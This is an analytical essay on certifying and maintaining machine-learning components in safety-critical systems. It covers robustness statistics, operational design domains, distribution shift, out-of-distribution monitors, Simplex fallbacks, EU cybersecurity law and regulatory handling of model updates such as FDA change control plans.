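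EASA's MLEAP project looked for practical ways to show that a model generalises. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on it, according to EASA. They tried promising methods on toy problems first and then on aviation cases. EASA says the final report, from May 2024, makes recommendations and proposes a generic development pipeline for putting the W-shaped process into practice. Applicants therefore have a procedure to follow, but they must still justify a bound for their own model and data.

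### A certificate in two stages

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose dividing certification into two stages. An authority first publishes an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the network must withstand. The developer then uses a statistical tool called RoMA to show that the network stays within the limit. This division makes sense because how much risk to accept is a political question, and because an independent laboratory can use the published number to repeat the test and contradict the certificate.

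RoMA runs the network on many randomly altered copies of a picture and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label for each copy. It then fits a normal curve to these scores and calculates how often the confidence in a wrong label would exceed a chosen threshold. If the scores don't look normally distributed, RoMA first tries to transform them so that they do. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many pictures of one class, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights.

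Assuming that scores follow a normal curve makes it possible to estimate very small probabilities. If the scores from 1,000 copies average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.50 is six standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, the probability of a score above that threshold is about one in a billion. But a sample of this size would rarely contain a score above 0.40, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve where there are no data.

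Suppose that one disturbance in 100,000 makes the network fail, perhaps because glare hits a particular part of the picture. A sample of 1,000 copies would miss every such case 99% of the time. The scores could then pass the test for normality, and the certificate would understate the failure rate by a factor of 10,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow weakness, so an unsafe system can be certified.

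Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact calculations on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, in under 16 minutes instead of hours. This is good evidence that RoMA can estimate moderate probabilities, but very little evidence that it can estimate one in a billion, because an error of even a hundredth of a percentage point is 100,000 times as large. When the tool tested language models on text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality test, although the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost in such cases. One of their remedies is to narrow the range of disturbances until the scores look normal, and to state in the certificate what was left out. This partly undoes the first stage, in which the authority was meant to fix the range, and it may exclude the most dangerous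 conditions.

The certified figure also leaves out two kinds of failure. gRoMA starts only from pictures that the network already classifies correctly, so a network that misses 5% of pedestrians in undisturbed pictures could still get an almost perfect score. Because RoMA draws its disturbances at random, the result also doesn't apply to an attacker, who can search for a harmful disturbance however rare it is. Levy and Perl exclude attacks deliberately, following the way aviation treats random faults.

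The paper's example, an emergency braking system for cars, divides a limit of one failure in a billion hours among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. The example includes no test pictures or measured failure rate, so it shows how the steps would fit together but doesn't show that any system could pass. It also compares a limit per hour with a probability per disturbed picture, without converting one into the other.

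Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, but they don't give the result. At their suggested confidence of 99%, the formula above gives 2.6 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take 84,000 years to test at a million a second. For a failure rate limit of one in 10,000, an authority could keep the first stage and replace RoMA with a plain count of failures on new pictures, which requires no assumption about the shape of a curve.

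### From missed pictures to missed signs

A system seldom acts on a single picture, so an authority also needs to know what a given error rate per picture means for safety. Pai's braking system uses a sign reader to warn pilots who are taxiing towards a "no entry" sign. From the aircraft's safety assessment, Pai derives a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation for the ML component, or one missed sign in 5,000. The component examines 12 pictures in a row and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If each picture has the same probability m of a miss, and the misses are independent, then

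P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 12. With m = 0.1, the component misses one sign in 20,000. It reaches the limit of one in 5,000 at m = 0.124. A network that overlooks every tenth picture would therefore be good enough, and developers can measure a rate of 10% with a manageable test.

The calculation covers only missed signs. Pai assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like a "no entry" sign and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they cover false detections. Requiring five pictures instead of six would make the system more tolerant of misses, but would also cause more false warnings.

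The assumption that errors are independent is the bigger problem, because errors tend to persist from one picture to the next. Pai acknowledges that the formula can therefore be used to set requirements but not to verify that a system meets them. Pai also argues that requirements derived from random errors are the "tolerable worst-case", because random errors lie between the best and worst cases, but this doesn't hold for the requirement per picture. If the network misses either all 12 pictures of a sign or none, a 10% miss rate per picture means that it misses 10% of the signs, 500 times the limit.

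A less extreme case is just as easy to overlook. Suppose low sun makes 1% of signs invisible to the network, and the network misses 5% of the pictures of all other signs. Its overall miss rate is about 6% per picture, well below the permitted 10%, but it still misses at least one sign in 100, 50 times the limit.

Developers should therefore count approaches to a sign instead of pictures. Under the 3 ÷ n rule, showing a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. Those approaches produce 180,000 pictures but count as 15,000 trials. Even 15,000 is too high a count if many of the approaches took place at the same airport on the same afternoon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to trials that may not be independent by letting assessors state how confident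 they are that one failure makes the next more likely.

Independence is just as hard to establish between separate programs. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three programs that run once a second and decide by majority vote, each of which fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million hours, but if they don't, the probability of failure could be as high as 1% per hour. To test whether they are independent, engineers would have to measure how often two programs fail together, which is too rare to measure in a system this reliable. The case for independence would be even weaker for three networks trained on the same pictures, since a gap in the data affects all of them.

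### Which claims a nuclear operator could justify

Nuclear regulators have long dealt with this problem by requiring less reliability from software. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited British guidelines under which a plant's safety analysis could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can show such a rate with 30,000 realistic demands. The plant needs other safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further.

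The safety consultancy Adelard examined AI components for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Its report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), concludes that operators cannot currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. It calls the difficulties of specifying and testing such components "effectively insurmountable" with present technology for all but the simplest applications. Testers can't concentrate on boundary values as they do with conventional software, because a neural network can fail on inputs far from any boundary.

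Developers can still make some narrower claims. They can use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the program around the model will not crash. If they split one data set into training and test parts, the test can show that the model fits data of that kind, but not that it will behave as intended in the plant, because both parts have the same gaps. Adelard also advises operators not to rely on a model's confidence scores, as there is little evidence that they match the probability of its answers being right.

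The main safety claim then has to be about the whole system. An operator would argue that the plant can tolerate a wrong answer from the AI component, or that something else will detect it in time. British operators must reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, so a component of modest reliability could be acceptable if it removes more risk than it adds. This might apply to a robot that enters a contaminated area in place of a worker.

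But the operator can multiply the systems' failure rates only if they fail independently. Suppose tests show that a network misses at most one dangerous condition in 1,000, and a conventional protection system at most one in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same condition at most once in ten million. But if both read the same faulty temperature sensor, the combination may be no better than the conventional system alone.

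## What if conditions change while the model stays the same?

A frozen network gives the same answer to the same picture for as long as it is in service, but its error rate can still change. Suppose the airport-sign reader misses 1% of signs in daylight and 10% at dusk, and 5% of its test pictures show dusk. Its measured miss rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

If the airline then moves flights into winter evenings and dusk makes up 40% of the pictures, the miss rate rises to 4.6%, even though the model is unchanged and every picture shows a condition that the developers tested. The 1.45% miss rate depended on a particular mix of lighting conditions, so a certificate based on it holds only while that mix stays roughly the same.

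Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the same is true of generalisation bounds. Developers therefore have to write down which conditions they assumed and how often they expected each one to occur.

### Writing the conditions down

Designers specify the conditions a component is meant to operate in as its operational design domain (ODD). In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues describe an ODD as a list of parameters, each with a permitted range and, where relevant, a distribution. Some parameters concern the surroundings, such as air temperature or the brightness of an image. Others concern the aircraft's own state, such as altitude and speed, or its health, such as whether the component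 has to cope with a failed sensor. The ranges together form a box with one dimension per parameter. The ODD is usually smaller than this box, because some combinations of values can't occur or the designers rule them out.

Their example is a component that works during take-off. Its ODD has two parameters, altitude and Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound:

0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4 and −1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft

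An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet is within both the speed and altitude ranges, but no runway is that high, so the designers exclude such combinations. They also have too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the network to altitudes at or above sea level. The whole component still has to serve airports below sea level, so something other than the network has to handle them.

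Designers can make mistakes even when an ODD has only two parameters. Heavy cargo aircraft, for example, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant the component for cargo aircraft too, their ODD is too small, and they may discover this only when the component is in service.

A missing parameter is harder to notice. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day, and the network may respond as if the aircraft were flying more slowly. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a take-off at Mach 0.3 that gets the response for Mach 0.225. Those numbers exaggerate the effect, since warming from −10 to 30 °C lowers the Mach number by only about 7%. But wings also produce less lift and engines less thrust in warm air, which can't be determined from altitude and Mach number.

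The table applies their categories to this component.

| Input during take-off | How it relates to the ODD | What can catch a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.4 at sea level | A valid corner of the network's range | Tests at the limits before approval, and a check for extreme values in operation |
| Mach 0.2 at −500 ft | Outside the network's range but inside the component's | A range check that sends the input to another function |
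| 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft after a scaling error | Looks ordinary | Comparison with a separate altitude source |
| Ordinary speed and altitude in unusually hot air | Inside the written ODD, though it should be outside | A better choice of parameters at design time, and sometimes a check on the output |

The case in the last row is the most troublesome because a monitor can't check a parameter that nobody listed. As Kaakai and colleagues point out, if the developers had known how to detect such inputs, they would already have added the parameter to the ODD.

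Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a fixed format for the list. Each row of their table names an attribute, marks it as included or excluded, and gives its permitted values, its expected distribution and, where possible, the sensor that supplies it. The system must not operate in an excluded condition. The format treats any attribute missing from the table as irrelevant to the system, and the developers must later validate that assumption. An assessor can therefore ask why air temperature is missing and expect evidence that it doesn't matter.

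### Why pictures resist this treatment

Checking an altitude against its range takes one comparison. Even a small camera image, 640 by 480, has 307,200 pixels, and if each pixel may take any brightness from 0 to 255, random noise passes the range check as easily as a picture of a runway. The parameters that matter, such as rain, glare or dirt on a sign, do not appear in the image as numbers. Werner and colleagues note that an image captures the weather only indirectly, although weather belongs in the ODD and in the training data. Developers can label their training images by weather, but the aircraft may have no instrument to measure it in flight.

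The list of attributes also has no natural end. Besides rain and glare, it could include peeling letters, a parked truck that hides half the sign, and a new illuminated sign that flickers on camera. Developers have to leave some attributes out, and each omission becomes an assumption.

Even a good list does not describe what the network has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. The ODD does include rare European signs, but the network may fail to learn one because too few training pictures show it, or because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A user who reads the ODD would learn only about the problem with the Chinese sign.

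### New inputs

Engineers speak of covariate shift when the inputs change but the correct answer to each input stays the same, as in the move to winter evenings. If x is the input and y the correct answer, p(x) changes while p(y | x) does not. Hodge and colleagues also list weather worse than the designers anticipated and equipment faults, such as a camera that produces blurred images or software that expects Celsius and receives Fahrenheit. Sampling bias has a similar effect from the first day of operation, because data on dangerous situations is expensive or risky to collect, so the training data contains too little of it.

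Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured such a loss in 2018, using a network they had trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC, the chance that it would rate a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, was 93% on new scans from the same two sources and 82% on scans from a third.

Part of that loss occurred because the original score overstated the network's ability to detect pneumonia. About 34% of the scans from one source showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other, and a network could identify a scan's source almost every time. Ranking the scans by source alone, without looking for pneumonia, would have scored 86%. A network could therefore score well at the original hospitals by using a shortcut that was useless elsewhere. The test used stored scans rather than a live deployment, but a hospital that bought the network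 would have been in the same position as the third source.

### The same input, a new right answer

The relation p(y | x) can change too. On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on streets with street lighting from 30 to 20 miles per hour. A lit street without speed signs looked the same before and after the change. A frozen model that inferred the limit from images of such streets would have been wrong by 10 miles per hour, except where the council had kept the old limit. Robustness to rain or sensor noise would not have helped, and rerunning the original approval test would have given the same score as before.

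Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from internet searches. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reported that these estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. One likely cause was that Google had changed its search service in ways that led people to make more health-related searches, so the same number of searches meant fewer sick people. Lazer and colleagues also suspected that the model had fitted chance patterns in its original data, so the change in how people searched probably explains only part of the error.

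The flu estimates were easy to check because official figures appeared a couple of weeks later. Most ML components have no such figures to check against, so someone has to collect recent inputs and label them under the current rules. This costs money and rarely happens unless the approval requires it.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor can warn that a system has left its ODD. For altitude or speed, a range check is enough. For pictures, engineers use out-of-distribution detection, which scores how unfamiliar each picture is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest detector treats low confidence from the network itself as a sign of an unfamiliar picture.

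ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, improves on this by rescaling the confidences and slightly altering each picture before scoring it. In one test, they trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object and then showed it pictures from another collection. With the threshold set so that each detector accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the simple detector also accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones, and ODIN accepted 4.3%. The comparison is too favorable to ODIN, because the team adjusted its settings using examples of unfamiliar pictures, and the developer of a safety-critical system doesn't know in advance what those will look like.

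Even ODIN's result would be hard to use in operation. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is foreign. Out of 100,000 pictures, the detector catches 96 of the 100 foreign ones but also raises 4,995 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms are false. At ten pictures a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds. Developers can make the system wait for several alarms in a row, but that delays its response in a real emergency. They can also raise the threshold, but then the detector misses more foreign pictures.

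Detectors do much worse when the foreign pictures resemble the familiar ones. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that Zhang, Yang and colleagues released in 2023, includes a network trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object. It scores detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random foreign picture as less familiar than a random familiar one. Using the network's own confidence scored 85% on clearly different pictures and 76% on similar ones. A stronger method called ASH scored 96% and 78%, so most of the improvement was on the easier pictures. Many of the dangerous cases are similar ones, such as a new design of "do not enter" sign, which will probably look a lot like the old one.

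Unfamiliarity also doesn't reliably predict error, since a network can read an unfamiliar sign correctly and misread a familiar one. No detector that uses only images could have flagged the new speed limit in Wales, because the streets looked the same.

Drift is easier to detect across many inputs than in a single one. In the example of the winter evenings, each picture taken at dusk is normal by itself, but a sample of 200 pictures would include about 80 taken at dusk instead of the expected ten or so. If the aircraft records the light level, engineers can detect this drift without labelling any signs. The check may come too late for the first evening flight, but the operator can learn from it that the certified error rate no longer applies.

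### Letting a simpler function take over

A monitor is of little use unless the system responds sensibly to its alarm. Kaakai and colleagues list several options, such as blocking the input, replacing the output or switching to another function. If the sign reader only assists a pilot who can see the signs, it can simply give no reading, but an aircraft that steers itself needs another way to stay safe.

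The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex component controls the system most of the time. A small decision function monitors where the system is heading and switches control to a simple, verified function while that function can still keep the system safe.

Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres per second towards a line that it must not cross. The simple function applies the brakes, which slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second squared. The braking distance is

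10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres

If the switch takes half a second, the aircraft covers another 5 metres. The decision function must therefore hand over at least 30 metres before the line, unless the aircraft has permission to cross. The proof depends on speed, position, braking force and delay, not on the network's behaviour. If the aircraft never exceeds 10 metres per second, it stops in time whatever the network does with the steering or throttle before the switch.

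This reduces what developers must prove about the model. They don't need to prove a limit on its error rate to address the danger of crossing the line. The model must still work well enough for the aircraft to be useful. A fallback that brakes too often can also cause accidents, especially on a busy road.

The proof of safety now depends on the fallback, which has its own ODD. If the taxiway is wet and the brakes slow the aircraft at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 55 metres to stop instead of 30. The aircraft's position also has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the network. An aircraft can't brake to a stop in flight, so a simple function that is safe on the ground may have no equivalent in the air.

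The decision function in this example checks the distance to the line, which results from the network's behaviour. This makes it a better basis for a safety argument than a detector that measures how similar an image is to the training data, because it works whatever caused the error.

### When the monitor and the model fail together

Where no such proof is available, developers have to rely on the monitor to notice the model's errors. The probability of an undetected error is

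P(model wrong) × P(monitor silent, given that the model is wrong)

As with the nuclear operator's network and protection system, developers can't multiply two separately measured failure rates to find how often the network and its monitor fail together. A monitor that relies on the network's confidence is likely to miss errors that the network makes with high confidence. If the network is wrong on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in ten of those errors, one approach in 10,000 has an undetected error, even if the monitor missed only one foreign picture in 1,000 in a separate test.

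To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses at most one model error in 1,000, developers need to test it on about 3,000 independent errors, and it must catch them all. If the model makes one error per 1,000 approaches, collecting those errors takes about three million approaches. Testing the model and monitor as a single system would take the same number. Splitting the system in two therefore saves testing only if developers also have a proof, as in the braking example, or provoke errors, for example by covering parts of signs. Provoked errors are easy to produce, but the monitor may find them easier to catch than natural ones.

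A shared camera or a shared gap in the training data makes such joint failures more likely. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing different kinds of input, such as a camera image with a radar reading, to catch data errors that look ordinary. This helps against a faulty sensor, but not against a condition the designers never considered for either sensor.

### When attackers improve

Attackers can become more capable while the product and its surroundings stay the same. A pattern of light that makes the sign reader fail may be too rare in ordinary operation to matter for years, then become dangerous once someone has a tool that can quickly find it and project it onto a sign. The conventional software around the network also becomes less secure over time, as people discover flaws that it contained from the start.

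Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that AI agents that search for such flaws undermine the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main rules apply from 11 December 2027. The Act does not demand flawless products. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks, to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and to deal with flaws that turn up later. Mayoral-Vilches identifies four assumptions behind this approach:

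- Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
- A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale.
- Attacks are rare enough to notice.
- Fixes keep pace with discoveries.

He thinks the Act can still work when a large number of new flaws are found, because manufacturers can decide which to fix first. But he argues that AI agents make the last three assumptions false. A product without known flaws offers little security if anyone can find a new one the following week for about $100. The manufacturer has to repeat the conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification" of the product, and a new attack tool does not modify the product.

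Mayoral-Vilches supports this with data on 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits. The median time from disclosure of a flaw to its first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025, and the share with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%. He acknowledges that the data cover only exploited flaws, which are under 1% of all published flaws, and that most of the fall happened before capable AI agents existed. He repeated the analysis with the EU's vulnerability database, but 99.8% of the records he used there also appear in an American catalogue, so this was barely an independent check. The data show that manufacturers have less time to patch, but not how much of the change is due to AI.

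As evidence of what AI agents can do, he cites a 2024 test in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions, but only 7% without them. On a 2025 benchmark built from 1,507 real vulnerabilities, the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time and also found 34 unreported flaws. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures understate his case.

He is right that the assessment is a snapshot, but the Act also gives manufacturers continuing duties. They must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. During that period they must test the product's security regularly, fix flaws without delay and update the risk assessment where applicable. If they have reason to believe a product no longer conforms, they must correct, withdraw or recall it. Breaches can bring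 fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A fuller notification must follow within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

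Mayoral-Vilches also claims, too strongly, that the Act has no mechanism that takes attackers' growing abilities into account. Article 57 requires authorities to act against even a compliant product if it presents both a significant cybersecurity risk and a risk to, for example, people's health or safety. They can order its withdrawal or recall. A new attack tool could create such a risk without any change to the product. However, an authority must first notice the problem and evaluate the product, which may take far longer than the attack.

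The duty to patch has a similar weakness. For the 54% of exploited flaws with an exploit by the day of disclosure, a later patch comes too late to prevent the first attacks, but it can still protect products that nobody has attacked yet.

Mayoral-Vilches would replace the single assessment with continuous conformity, in which an AI agent keeps testing and defending the product. When he installed the defence on two robots, the share of objectives an attacking agent achieved fell from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. His company, Alias Robotics, sells the defensive product. That product also includes a conventional firewall and other hardening, so the comparison doesn't show how much the AI agent contributed. An agent that blocks commands on a moving machine could also cause an accident by blocking the wrong one, so the machine's safety approval would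 have to cover the agent too.

The European Union excluded medical devices, motor vehicles, marine equipment and certified aviation products from the Act because they have their own rules. The Act therefore covers the lawn mower but not the sign reader on an approved aircraft. But any approval that treats security as a property of a fixed design has the same problem.

For products the Act does cover, a buyer can reasonably read the CE mark as evidence about security at the time of sale and a promise of maintenance until the support period ends. That promise is easier to keep for ordinary code than for a trained model. A programmer can often fix a faulty line without changing the rest, but fixing a flaw in a network's weights may require retraining, which produces a model that the original evidence does not cover.

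## What happens to the certificate when the model is updated?

Suppose the developers of the airport-sign reader add pictures taken at dusk to the training set and retrain the network. On the same test pictures, the old version missed 5% of signs and the new one misses 4%. These two figures don't show which signs each version misses. They are related by

new error − old error = share newly wrong − share newly right

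so the new version may have corrected 3% of the answers and spoiled another 2%. If most of the spoiled ones come from one airport, pilots there have lost a function that worked the week before.

### How often an update breaks something

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call answers that go from right to wrong "negative flips". Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained one network on half of the classes and a larger one on all of them, then compared the two on the original half. The error rate fell by 3.23 percentage points, from 25.55% to 22.32%, even though 6.14% of the test pictures went from right to wrong, so 9.37% must have gone from wrong to right.

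If the two networks had made mistakes independently, the share of negative flips would have been the old network's accuracy times the new network's error rate, or 0.7445 × 0.2232 = 16.6%. The measured share was 37% of that, so the networks shared many mistakes, but each also made many of its own.

This was a large update, with twice as many classes and a new network trained from scratch. Retraining the sign reader on some extra pictures should cause fewer flips. But changing only a small part of a network doesn't guarantee few flips. When Ricci and colleagues retrained just the last layer of another network, again to double its number of classes, 7.08% of the test pictures flipped from right to wrong.

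Developers can't always retrain on all the old data. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that privacy law may have forced a company to delete old patient images. If the company continues training the network on new images alone, the network can lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in a stored sample of old images reduces the loss.

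Training methods can also reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues give extra weight during training to agreement with the old network on samples that the old network got right. Ricci and colleagues combined this idea with a bias in favour of the old classes. In the ImageNet test, this cut the error rate to 19.84% and negative flips to 3.49%, which still leaves about one picture in 29 newly wrong.

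An accuracy test does not reveal every regression. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), an update can also make a model lose robustness on individual samples. For example, the old and new versions of the sign reader might both read a clean picture correctly, but only the new one misreads it when an attacker alters a few pixels.

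A retest can therefore restore a claim about the average error rate, but claims about particular inputs need separate work. A proof that the old network withstands small changes to a certain picture does not apply to the new weights. The German Aerospace Center's Safety Nets have a similar problem because their lookup table stores one network's mistakes. Retraining changes those mistakes, and the table has no entries for the new ones.

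### Aviation asks what each change affects

In Europe and the United States, the holder of a type certificate classifies each design change as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and a major one usually needs the authority's own approval. For software, engineers also do a change impact analysis. They follow the recorded links from whatever changed to everything that depends on it, then repeat the affected reviews and tests.

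Change impact analysis works well for written code. If the landing-gear warning has to sound at 600 feet instead of 500, engineers can find the requirement, the line of code and the few tests that contain the number. Retraining usually changes nearly every weight in a network, so engineers cannot use the analysis to identify an unaffected part of it. They can still use it to avoid retesting the surrounding parts, such as the camera and the code that runs the network's calculations. For the network itself, the safe choice is to repeat all the tests, even if the developers added only 50 pictures to the training data.

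### The FDA approves changes in advance

In the US, the FDA generally requires a follow-on submission when a medical device on the market needs changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A 2022 statute created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no further submission.

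The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts:

- The description of modifications states which specific changes the manufacturer plans to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release the update.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and the measures that limit the risks.

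The FDA's current guidance, issued in August 2025, is not binding. González and colleagues explain that a plan can cover compatibility with new scanners, retraining, a new architecture or a small extension to another group of patients. It can't cover a new intended use or changes that introduce new risks.

### One plan in use

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a PCCP. Version 1 used only CT scans. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those data are missing, version 2 falls back on version 1.

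*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the 300 patients from the original approval study, 83 of whom had IPF. The plan had set two conditions in advance for version 2 to pass. The data had to rule out a loss of more than ten percentage points in sensitivity or specificity, and version 2 had to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%.

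| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF whom the program flagged | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without IPF whom it did not flag | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals stay well above −10, so version 2 passed. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of the patients and gave different answers for the other ten. The percentages in the table correspond to three more correct answers in each group, a net gain of six, so eight of the ten answers must have changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. These two negative flips affected 0.7% of the patients, a far smaller share than in the ImageNet tests, probably because version 2 keeps the old network as one of its parts.

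Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also report a paired significance test with p = 1.00. The test apparently compared how many patients each version flagged. Both versions flagged 63, so the test could not have detected a difference in accuracy.

The ten-point margin is generous. If version 2 had found three fewer IPF patients instead of three more, the interval would have run from about −9.1 to +1.2, and version 2 would still have passed the comparison. But its sensitivity would have been 37%, which is probably too close to 30% to meet the original target with only 83 IPF patients. A plan therefore needs a fixed minimum as well as a comparison. It also matters that the comparison is with the version the FDA authorised, because if each version were compared only with the one before it, five updates could each lose two points and all still pass.

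Reusing the same patients made the comparison precise and inexpensive, but their scans date from 2005 to 2018, so the results don't show how well version 2 works with newer scanners. If a company tested many candidate versions on these 300 patients, the best score would be partly due to luck. IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve, took part in the study, so an independent test on new patients would be useful.

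### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined how often manufacturers use this option. As Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the study found a plan for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Public documents for 72% of the plans covered all four elements the team looked for: the three parts above and a plan for notifying users.

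*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies evidently counted devices differently, but in both, a large majority of devices have no plan.

Dabek and colleagues could not identify what holds manufacturers back. One likely obstacle is that a company has to know what it will want to change before seeing the device in use. Many manufacturers may not intend to change the model at all. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had a reported update with new data.

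### The AI Act and "substantial modification"

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

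This resembles a PCCP, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give about planned changes, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law. A provider might write "we will retrain the model every quarter on new data" and treat any retraining as foreseen. A notified body could object to such a vague plan for a medical device, but for hiring software, usually nobody except the provider has to read the plan before sale.

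An update can also change who is responsible for the system, because under the Act, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own patients' data, in a way the maker had not planned, could therefore become responsible for the whole conformity assessment.

Many updates that need no new assessment will still change how people should use the system. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe a doctor who has learned when to trust a program and then sees it give a different answer for the same input, with no way of finding out why. They oppose announcing every update because users would soon stop reading the notices. Instead, they suggest thresholds for changes that matter to a particular group of users. For Fibresolve, a useful notice might state that about one patient in 30 will get a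 different answer and describe who those patients tend to be.

### Cars: a certificate for the update process

Under UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, an approval authority audits a road vehicle manufacturer's system for managing software updates and issues a certificate of compliance valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must identify the software versions in its vehicles, protect updates against tampering, inform the vehicle's user, and make sure a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe state. It must also assess whether each update affects anything covered by the type approval. If so, it must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests.

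The certificate suits manufacturers that send out updates every few weeks, because the authority doesn't have to examine each one. But it confirms that the company handles updates properly, not that the new driving model is better than the old one. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update matters, which is difficult for a retrained network. Engineers can establish that a new music player doesn't affect the brakes, but they can't establish by inspection that a network retrained to recognise roadworks still recognises cyclists as well as before.

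A gradual release helps to some extent. If a manufacturer first updates 10,000 cars and each drives 50 kilometres a day, they cover seven million kilometres in two weeks. If a certain kind of failure never occurs in that distance, the 3 ÷ n rule puts its rate below about one in 2.3 million kilometres. A trial like this would catch a network that often brakes for no reason. Fatal accidents are much rarer, at roughly one death per 130 million kilometres in the United States, so the trial could easily miss an update that doubled that rate.

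### Models that never stop learning

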